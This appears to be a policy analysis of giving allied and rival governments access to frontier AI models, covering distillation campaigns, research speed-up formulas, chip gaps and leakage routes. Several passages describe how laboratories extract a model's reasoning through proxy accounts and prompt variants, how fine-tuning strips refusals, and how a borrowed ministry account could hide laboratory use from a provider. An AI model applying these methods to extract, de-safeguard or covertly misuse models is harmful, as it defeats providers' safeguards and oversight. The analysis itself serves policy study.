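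The provider can also switch off remote access, as Anthropic did for everyone in June. The recipient then keeps the code it has already written but loses the assistant. But a government that builds a model into its ministries or armed forces will want a promise that this won't happen. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that a presidential memorandum bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying AI that American forces depend on without the government's approval. An ally that obtained the same protection would have something much closer to permanent access.

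With a high-volume allowance, a laboratory can run hundreds of agents at once instead of giving each researcher an assistant. It can also collect enough answers to train a model on them (distillation). The laboratory still needs chips to run the agents' experiments, and Anthropic argued in its May paper on China that distillation also takes a minimum amount of compute to do well.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. Usually the recipient uploads the examples, while the provider does the training and keeps the resulting weights. A foreign laboratory could get an assistant adapted to its private code and the quirks of its chips. The provider would see the examples, and could probably infer the purpose if they included thousands of training logs. But fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse requests, so a safeguard that relies on refusals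 may fail.

Whoever holds the weights can do all this in private. They can run as many copies as their chips allow, read the model's full reasoning and train away its safeguards. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without first assembling a talented research staff. A leaked system could therefore keep improving. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether AI will be able to improve itself rapidly. A lawful recipient of the weights would have the same technical options as a thief.

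A provider could instead put the weights in the recipient's country on sealed machines that only the provider can administer. If the seal holds, an ally could use the model as it would remotely, without getting a copy, while keeping its data in its own country.

Training methods are useful even to a developer that has no access to the leader's model. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of four a year. If that is right, a developer whose methods are a year out of date would gain about as much from learning the current ones as from quadrupling its chips. The real gain may be smaller, because some methods presumably help only at a scale that a small developer can't reach. But once a developer has learned the methods, nobody can take that knowledge back, and the developer can apply it to every model it trains afterwards.

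### Distillation and research use

Chinese laboratories have used American models in two ways that people often confuse. One is distillation, which typically goes like this:

1. The laboratory collects or invents a large number of tasks of the kind it wants its own model to do well.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with as much of the written reasoning as it can get.
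3. It throws out the bad answers.
4. It trains its own model to produce the good ones.

The other is research use, in which the stronger model writes code, runs experiments and suggests ideas. The laboratory uses the answers in its software and plans, and doesn't need to train a model on them.

Some work falls in between. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide rewards for training. The new model learns from Claude's judgement without being trained on its sentences. This looks like distillation to anyone trying to detect it, because the laboratory has to send a great many similar requests.

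Anthropic gives an example of a distillation prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

A provider can tell much less from the volume of requests on a single account. By Anthropic's count, the phone maker Xiaomi sent Claude about 400,000 requests over 20 days through some 1,500 accounts. Each account averaged only about 13 requests a day, fewer than many office workers send. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. To find campaigns like these, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic has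 done so using shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical data about the requests.

Research use has no such signature. A question about why a training run became unstable could come from a rival laboratory, a student or a retailer training a model to sort invoices. Programmers and their agents send varied requests about private code for hours at a time. A laboratory with hundreds of agents will produce a lot of traffic, but so will a bank rewriting its old software. Providers can limit AI research use directly, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, but they first have to recognise it.

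Several cases have nevertheless come to light:

- Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for model development, create practice environments for training and study model architectures.
- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, had Claude score and filter training data, write tasks and implement tests.
- SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs.
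- MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for internal software development.

The first three come from Anthropic's September report, and the last from a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI. All four companies were also distilling American models, which is probably how their research use was discovered. A laboratory that used Claude only for programming, under a plausible company name, might never have attracted attention.

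### The campaigns against American models

In its first large disclosure, in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

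Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Other American developers reported similar activity. In the same month, OpenAI wrote to members of the House committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", Defense One (2026) reports. Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security.

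On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote in a memorandum to the heads of government departments that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts but named no company. He committed the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them build defences and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

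The campaigns then grew, or Anthropic got better at finding them. Its September report gives these counts for five companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
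| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

(The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the counts cover all three months.)

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up its own proxy service through a shell company. The three security agencies' advisory, published the same month, named six companies. It included StepFun, which Anthropic had not mentioned, but left out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

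These counts overstate the amount of training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model got Claude's answers. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may have served only to answer the customer.

Much of the effort went into extracting Claude's reasoning, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. Alibaba added a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. An unnamed laboratory tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different extraction technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic responded by having Claude summarise its reasoning and by making it harder to alter earlier parts of a conversation. A government with ordinary remote access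 would also get only summaries, so it would receive somewhat less than the model's developer has.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February allegations that they distilled Claude when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June, after Anthropic had accused it in a letter. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is common across the industry.

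Distillation is common, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But that does not rebut the allegation about fake accounts. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai complains instead that the White House memorandum aims to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. This is a fair description of American policy, but the campaigns could still have happened.

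Some of the evidence comes from sources other than the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)).

### How much the campaigns helped

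Distillation clearly works, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it saved any Chinese laboratory. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Laboratories also kept building new account networks after bans, which suggests that they found the results worth the effort.

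Kratsios wrote in his memorandum that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). He added that they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost (reported by ASIS International). A rival's benchmark scores may therefore overstate how much it has gained.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, calling distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They said it significantly shortened the companies' development times. They give no figure for either claim in the executive summary or in the account of individual companies. They infer distillation's central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows that distillation was valuable, but it doesn't show what the companies could have done without it.

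The agencies' dates are also inconsistent. They list models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of the mismatch, but the stated period cannot be right for the whole list. This makes the advisory a poor basis for estimating how much the distillation campaigns contributed to each DeepSeek model. It casts little doubt on whether the campaigns took place, since several companies observed them separately.

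In the spring, Just Security judged that the public record did not yet show how important distillation was to any particular laboratory. In late October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) still found no measure of distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

In November, American developers tightened their defences while Washington restricted Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres, which created something like a natural experiment. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was among the releases that fell behind schedule, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten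 Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

Moonshot's forecast is about chips, and there is no comparable forecast for losing access to American models. Both restrictions tightened at about the same time, so it isn't possible to tell from the delays how much each contributed. The delays are weak evidence that model access mattered and rather better evidence that compute did.

None of this measures research use. Anthropic's numbers are counts of exchanges, and a single exchange that fixes a serious bug in a training run may be worth more than a thousand routine answers. An ally that obeys the terms of service and never distils anything would benefit mainly through research use, but the evidence on that is a handful of cases with no estimate of the time saved.

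### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A developer can use a new model in its own research before anybody outside has it. In March 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Selected partners got the model only in April, and the general public never got it. By September, the strongest Claude model on general sale was Fable, which has additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained restricted.

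A foreign developer with access only to a released model gets a smaller research speed-up than a laboratory with a better internal model. Suppose a laboratory works at 1.8 times the ordinary pace with its internal model, but would work at only 1.6 times with its released model. Over three months, the laboratory does 5.4 months of ordinary work, while a foreign developer using the released model with the same chips and staff does 4.8. By the time the laboratory releases its internal model, it may already have the next one.

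These figures are invented, and a real foreign developer would usually be further behind because the leader has also built its own tools around the model. For instance, Anthropic's automated code reviewer works with the company's own code and does not come with a customer's subscription.

Delaying a model's release also withholds more capability as AI research speeds up, because models improve more during the same delay. If research keeps accelerating, the developer's decision about when to release will matter more, and the government's decision about who gets access afterwards may matter less.

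Securing the unreleased model then becomes very important. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but one Russian-speaking criminal group tried to reach a pre-release Claude model. The group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed.

Governments have limited information about how developers use models internally before release. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the American and British safety institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking those that developers used internally. A safety institute with early access may see a model somewhat before other outsiders do, but it doesn't get the months of use that the developer has already had.

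### A ministry that could lend its account

A finance ministry might want a frontier model only to translate documents and check tax returns. Neither task speeds up AI research, so premise 2 is false for the ministry's own use. But the same country may have a national laboratory with plenty of chips and plans to train a large model. The ministry could lend the laboratory its account, so the American official might reasonably treat the ministry's access as access for the laboratory too.

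The laboratory's gain depends on what it can already buy. In most allied countries it could subscribe to any model on general sale, so borrowing the ministry's account for the same model would add nothing except perhaps a larger usage allowance. The loan matters if the ministry has a restricted model. A ministry that translates documents and checks tax returns probably doesn't need one, so the official could offer it a public model instead of refusing outright.

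If the ministry gets the restricted model through remote access, the size of its allowance limits the damage. An allowance for a few hundred clerks could support a few dozen researchers, but probably not a large number of agents. The provider might also notice if usage shifted from translations in many languages during office hours to a laboratory's agents producing experiment code and training logs all night. The security agencies advise American companies to look for similar warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage.

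A careful borrower could avoid most of them. Tax offices maintain a lot of software, so a moderate amount of programming would look normal. Tax records are confidential, so the ministry would have a good reason to insist that the provider store no requests. The provider would then have little evidence besides the volume and timing of requests. In one criminal case that Anthropic investigated, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for roughly three weeks. A laboratory borrowing an account with the owner's help could probably continue for longer, since nobody would report the key missing.

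The ministry might instead cite the secrecy of tax records as a reason to run the model in its own data centre. If it gets the weights on machines it controls, the laboratory needs only a copy, and the ministry's allowance no longer limits how much the laboratory can use the model. The provider would see no traffic at all. Even if the ministry later regretted lending the weights, it could not be sure of getting every copy back.

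## Whether shared access narrows the leader's lead

Suppose the laboratory that borrowed the ministry's model belongs to a rival or passes its results to one. The rival's research speeds up, but the leader's is also advancing, probably faster. The effect on the lead depends on both speeds, how many chips the rival has, and what the rival could have used instead of the borrowed model.

### How the gap changes over a year

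Let *G* be the capability gap at the start, in months of progress at the ordinary pace. Let the leader work at *a* times that pace and the rival at *b* times. After *T* months the leader has added *aT* months of progress and the rival *bT*, so the gap is

*G* + (*a* − *b*)*T*.

A rival that uses the shared model as a research assistant changes only *b*. If *b* rises by 0.1, the gap after a year is 1.2 months smaller than it would have been, whatever the values of *G* and *a*.

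Suppose the leader is 6 months ahead and works at twice the ordinary pace. The rival works at 1.5 times the ordinary pace without the shared model and 1.68 times with it.

| | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 6 months | 6 months |
| Leader's progress in 12 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Rival's progress in 12 months | 18 months | 20.2 months |
| Gap after 12 months | 12 months | 9.8 months |
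| Calendar lag after 12 months | 6 months | 4.9 months |

The calendar lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed of 2, so it was 3 months at the start. The lead therefore grows in both columns, but more slowly with sharing. It would shrink only if *b* exceeded *a*.

Sharing may also change *a* slightly. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a developer divides its compute between serving customers, capabilities research and safety research, so chips that serve a foreign government are not available for research. But the developer can use the revenue from customers to buy more chips. The two effects probably nearly cancel out.

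### Why chips limit the gain

The figure of 1.68 comes from a simple formula for research speed:

speed = compute^0.6 × labour^0.4.

Labour here means all the thinking and coding that goes into research, whether people or AI models do it. Suppose that the rival's existing models let its staff do 3 times as much of this work as they could alone, and that the shared model raises the multiple to 4. Labour then grows by a third. But the rival has no more chips for its experiments than before, so its speed grows by a factor of only (4/3)^0.4, or about 1.12, which takes *b* from 1.5 to 1.68.

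To match the leader's speed of 2 through labour alone, the rival would have to raise its multiple from 3 to about 6.2. It could also match the leader by keeping its existing models and acquiring 62% more compute. In this formula, withholding chips is much more effective than withholding models.

The exponents are assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses 0.5 for compute, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. If labour also had an exponent of 0.5, the shared model would raise the rival's speed by 15% instead of 12%.

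The kind of access matters here too, because AI labour itself needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running AI researchers, for their experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. With remote access, the rival can keep all its own chips for experiments, whereas running the weights itself would use some of those chips. Weights give the rival more in most other ways, but if it is very short of chips, a generous remote allowance may speed up its research more.

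### Can research labour replace compute?

The formula assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat, however few chips there are. If every idea needs a large experiment and the chips are already in use, extra labour adds nothing, and sharing the model does not change *b*. But if clever researchers can learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments, labour can make up for much of the missing compute.

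Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one eventually holds everything up. Above 1 they are substitutes. The formula above is the case of exactly 1. Keeping the same weights and changing only the elasticity gives these results for the same rival:

| Elasticity | Rise in the rival's speed | Gap after 12 months | Calendar lag |
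|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 12.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.7 | 8% | 10.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 1 | 12% | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 2.58 | 18% | 8.7 months | 4.3 months |

The elasticities of 0.7 and 2.58 come from the debate over whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that it probably would. Experimental compute and software efficiency have both been growing about three to four times a year, which suggests that experiments matter. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7, and Epoch AI calculates that a value this low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. But manufacturing is not much like AI research, for which Epoch AI concedes it knows of no good estimate.

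Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute can substitute for staff. They used data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If laboratories shift their spending towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to staff, the two are substitutes. The laboratories did shift their spending this way, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

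They then changed one assumption, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as expected if experiments and labor are complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

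The data cannot show which of these versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

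Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, which is some reason to doubt that the elasticity of substitution between raw compute and researchers is near zero. If the two had to be used in fixed proportions, one of them should have become a hard limit long ago. This evidence is weaker if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

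More recent work does not settle the question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research could improve these extrapolations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can take over the thinking that people now do in research, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that experiments become the bottleneck.

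Anthropic wrote in its May paper on China that algorithmic improvements come from compute and can't substitute for it, because finding them takes many experiments. It also objected in the paper that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their research. Both claims can be true, but the more Chinese research is limited by chips, the less American models can be adding to it.

### Better judgement may matter more than extra hands

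This section has so far assumed that the shared model only adds more labour of the same quality. The model might also choose better experiments, which would most benefit a laboratory with few chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if compute is the bottleneck, a laboratory has reason to run an automated researcher only if its ideas are better than those of the laboratory's best human researcher.

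*TasteVal* (2026) measures this ability as a compute multiplier, or how much further an AI researcher makes a given amount of experimental compute go. In one comparison, a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that thought longer was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version at its highest setting, but its total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

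*TasteVal* equates a 1.38-fold gain with 1.4 months of progress between successive models. At that rate, the multiplier doubles about every three months. If a shared model three months ahead of the rival's own really doubled the value of the rival's experiments, the rival's speed in the formula above would rise from 1.5 to almost 2.3. The rival would then be faster than the leader, and the gap would shrink from 6 months to under 3 in a year.

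This is probably far too high for a real laboratory. Benchmark tasks are smaller than frontier research and have clearer scores. People still choose most of the experiments at leading companies, and a better model helps only where it would have chosen better than they did. But as models come to direct more of the research, judgement could become the main thing a shared model provides, and a shortage of chips would no longer be a reason to expect sharing to have little effect.

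### What the rival already has

In the worked example, the rival's own models already tripled its research labour. Leaving them out would make the shared model look much more important, because going from no AI to a labour multiple of 4 raises speed by 74%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it by 12%. Only the 12% is counterfactual uplift. If the rival's own models already gave it a multiple of 3.5, the rise would be about 5%, and the gap after a year would be 11 months instead of 12.

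Open-weight models are good alternatives. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

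Anyone can download Kimi, a Chinese model about three months behind the best one on sale, or Ergo, which is about six months behind. A rival laboratory that no American company will deal with can still use Kimi. An allied government that refuses to run Chinese models on security grounds can use Ergo instead. The same American model may therefore add more for a cautious ally than for a laboratory in Beijing, although the ally is less likely to do anything worrying with it.

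Raschka's figures measure lag in calendar days. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and at that speed 93 days equal almost six months of progress at the earlier pace. The gap in progress can also widen while the lag in days holds steady. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The open developers had gained a week by the calendar, but the gap had grown from a little over two months of progress at the earlier pace to about four.

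Other measurements differ, partly because the leaders release models in bursts:

- On Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points. When it came out on 23 October, only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it, with 58, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted.
- By 4 December Kimi trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).
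- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026 on its own capabilities index.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

The last result suggests that open models are somewhat worse than their public scores indicate. The true gap could also be wider because Raschka counts only publicly sold models, and American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A restricted model such as Mythos may therefore add more than the 93 days imply. But Anthropic observed in May that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models private, so China's best model may be better than its best open one.

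The advantage from access to any one model is also temporary. If open-weight developers match today's best public model in three months, a rival with access to that model gains little from it afterwards. In the worked example, three months of access narrow the gap by about half a month. To narrow it by the full 2.2 months, the rival needs access to each new model as it appears, for a year. An official who approves one model without promising its successors therefore gives the rival much less than 2.2 months.

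### American and Chinese compute

China is furthest behind in chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against roughly 6 million at Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip for the year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. With both gaps combined, Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much compute. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

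AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and its supply is a major constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory should grow from almost 3 times to 9 times, so Huawei will lose in chip performance most of what it gains in memory.

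Some comparisons exaggerate Nvidia's lead over Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations has argued that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. But if Nvidia's output is 25 times Huawei's, as Somala and Bye claim, a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to four times Nvidia's present output. The two claims can't both be close to right, and Somala and Bye show how they reached theirs.

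Individual sites show a similar difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, and then how many chips that power could run. The estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

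China has far less trouble finding places to put chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States. If China could buy more American chips, it could probably house many of them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

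Chinese laboratories can also use more compute than domestic production provides, because they have smuggled American chips and rented others abroad, although a rule of November 2026 restricts the renting. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If research compute differed by the same ratio and labour were equal, the formula implies that American research would be 4.2 times as fast as Chinese research. If the leader worked at twice the ordinary pace, the rival would work at less than half the ordinary pace and fall behind by another 18 months of ordinary progress every year.

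Nothing like this has happened. The leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have stayed roughly two to six months behind at launch since 2024. A laboratory's share of its country's compute matters more than the national total, and perhaps Chinese laboratories use more of their compute for research. But part of the explanation must be that rivals build partly on others' work. They read published research, hire experienced people, and study and distil released models. The rival's speed therefore depends partly on the leader's, so a formula that treats *a* and *b* as independent will overestimate how quickly a chip-poor rival falls behind.

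Anthropic believes that cutting off illicit chips and illicit model access could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It does not say how much each would contribute. In the worked example, a year of research access shortens the calendar lag by 1.1 months. Unless shared models greatly improve a rival's judgement, most of a lead that large would therefore have to come from cutting off illicit chips and stopping distillation.

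### Building on the leader's newest model

Some people doubt that recursive self-improvement would protect a leader at all. Suppose a company builds three generations of models, each with the help of the one before. A follower gets access to the third and uses it to build a fourth. The follower then has the best model in the world without having paid to develop the first two.

Shared access may matter more as AI does more of the research. Today a customer gets the model without the leader's private methods and experience. A model that could do all of a laboratory's research would contain much of that knowledge or could rediscover it quickly. One transfer could then give a follower the benefit of years of work. The leader would also lose more from a single theft.

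But the follower needs the newest model, and the leader may keep that for itself, sell a weaker or narrower version, or limit how much outsiders can use it. The follower also needs enough compute to train the fourth generation, which will probably cost more than any of the first three. If it cannot get the leader's private training methods from the model, it has to find them by experiment, which takes more compute.

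The leader also has the third-generation model. It got the model first, knows it better and is presumably using it to build the fourth. A follower with the same model saves money, but if it has fewer chips, it still works more slowly and doesn't overtake the leader. To do that, it would need another advantage, such as more compute or better researchers, or the leader would have to slow down, either for safety reasons or because the law forced it to.

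The argument is much stronger for weights than for remote access. Remote access gives a follower a better assistant but leaves its own best model as far behind as before. Transferring the weights gives the follower the leader's model, which reduces *G* as well as raising *b*. Suppose the leader in the worked example hands over the weights of its best released model while it has an internal model 3 months of ordinary progress ahead. *G* drops at once from 6 months to 3. With the follower working at 1.68 times the ordinary pace, the gap after a year is 6.8 months, compared with 9.8 for remote access and 12 for no sharing.

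This treats a copied model as equal to one the rival built. That is right for immediate uses, but it overstates the rival's position if the rival can't train a successor. A country that received the weights but had no large training programme would match the leader's released models for a few months and then fall behind again.

### When gains flow in both directions

Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models what happens when improvements spread between developers. For a single developer, the central quantity is a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that depends on the same two effects as Eth and Davidson's *r*. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

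With several developers, each also gains from the others' improvements. Suppose, using invented values, that two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own and also pass on 0.3 of their gains to each other. If both improve by one unit, in the next cycle each gains 0.8 units from its own work and 0.3 from the other's, or 1.1 in total. Because 1.1 is greater than 1, the pair is self-amplifying, although neither developer would be alone.

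The number for such a pair is 0.8 plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If the leader passes on 0.3 and gets nothing back, the product is zero and the number stays at 0.8. The rival benefits for several cycles, but the gains fade. If 0.05 comes back, the number rises to 0.92. It exceeds 1 only if more than about 0.13 comes back.

So in this model, exchange between open research communities can set off a joint explosion, while a leak to a rival that keeps its own discoveries secret helps the rival catch up but can't set one off by itself. Burtsev simulates three situations and compares how long the first developer takes to get from a capability level labelled artificial general intelligence to a much higher one labelled superintelligence. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years. Competing blocs of countries take about 4.4 years, with 20% more research effort and a year's delay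 before gains spread. An open network takes 2.8 years, with 20% less effort than the closed laboratories.

Burtsev chose these inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured the transfers between real developers. But the model includes a possibility that the sum for the gap omits: an ally with good researchers who publish their results, or sell their tools to American laboratories, would speed up the leader as well as itself. If sharing a model raised *a* and *b* equally, the lead in months of progress would be the same as without sharing, and both countries' models would improve faster.

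## Which governments the argument covers, and what the United States did in 2026

A faster foreign laboratory threatens the American lead only if it belongs to a rival or its results reach one. Most of the governments that sought American models in 2026 were allies. For an ally, the first half of premise 3 depends on whether it has a laboratory and enough compute to build frontier models, and on whether access would leak from it to a country that has both.

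| Recipient | Means of building frontier models | How a speed-up could reach a rival |
|---|---|---|
| China | Several strong laboratories, short of chips | Directly |
| Britain | Excellent researchers, many at American companies; little public compute | Leakage |
| France | One well-known laboratory, behind the leaders | Leakage, or the weights that the laboratory publishes |
| United Arab Emirates | Large data centres, small laboratories | Leakage, including through shared data centres |
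| A small ally such as Estonia | None | Leakage |

The argument applies straightforwardly to China. Chinese laboratories are the rival, and although they are short of chips, they have enough to turn faster research into better models. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so officials have no Chinese requests to grant or refuse. The practical problem is stopping fake accounts and resellers.

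Britain's leading laboratory, Google DeepMind in London, belongs to an American company and already has Google's own models. Isambard-AI, the British government's most powerful AI computer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has roughly fifteen times as much compute, by Cottier and Bye's estimate. A shared model could speed up some useful British research, but Britain could not train a competitor to Claude on its public computers any time soon.

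The French company Mistral trains its own models and publishes the weights of many of them. If an American model sped up Mistral's research, Chinese laboratories could download the resulting open models, but they would gain little at present because Mistral's open models are weaker than China's best. An official who still wanted to refuse France the technology would have to count France itself as a rival. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes Europe as a competitor, a partner and a restraint on the United States. However, competition for customers is a reason for commercial protection, and it would apply equally to a model that was useless for AI research.

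It is harder to say whether the argument covers the United Arab Emirates. In 2025 the country agreed with Washington on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about a fifth of the data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count in all of China. In the formula for research speed, extra labour speeds up a laboratory by the same percentage however many chips it has, so a shared model saves more months of work where chips are plentiful. But American companies are to run much of the campus, and Emirati laboratories are small. The country's business ties with China are probably the larger worry. G42, its main AI group, had Chinese investments and Huawei equipment, which it agreed to give up around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

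For Estonia, the argument depends entirely on leakage. In the worked example, a rival with a full year's research access narrowed the gap by 2.2 months. A 5% chance of such access leaking through Estonia would mean an expected loss of about three days.

### How access leaks onward

Access can leak through theft, resale, staff or shared data centres. There are public cases of most of these, but none involved an allied government passing a frontier model to China.

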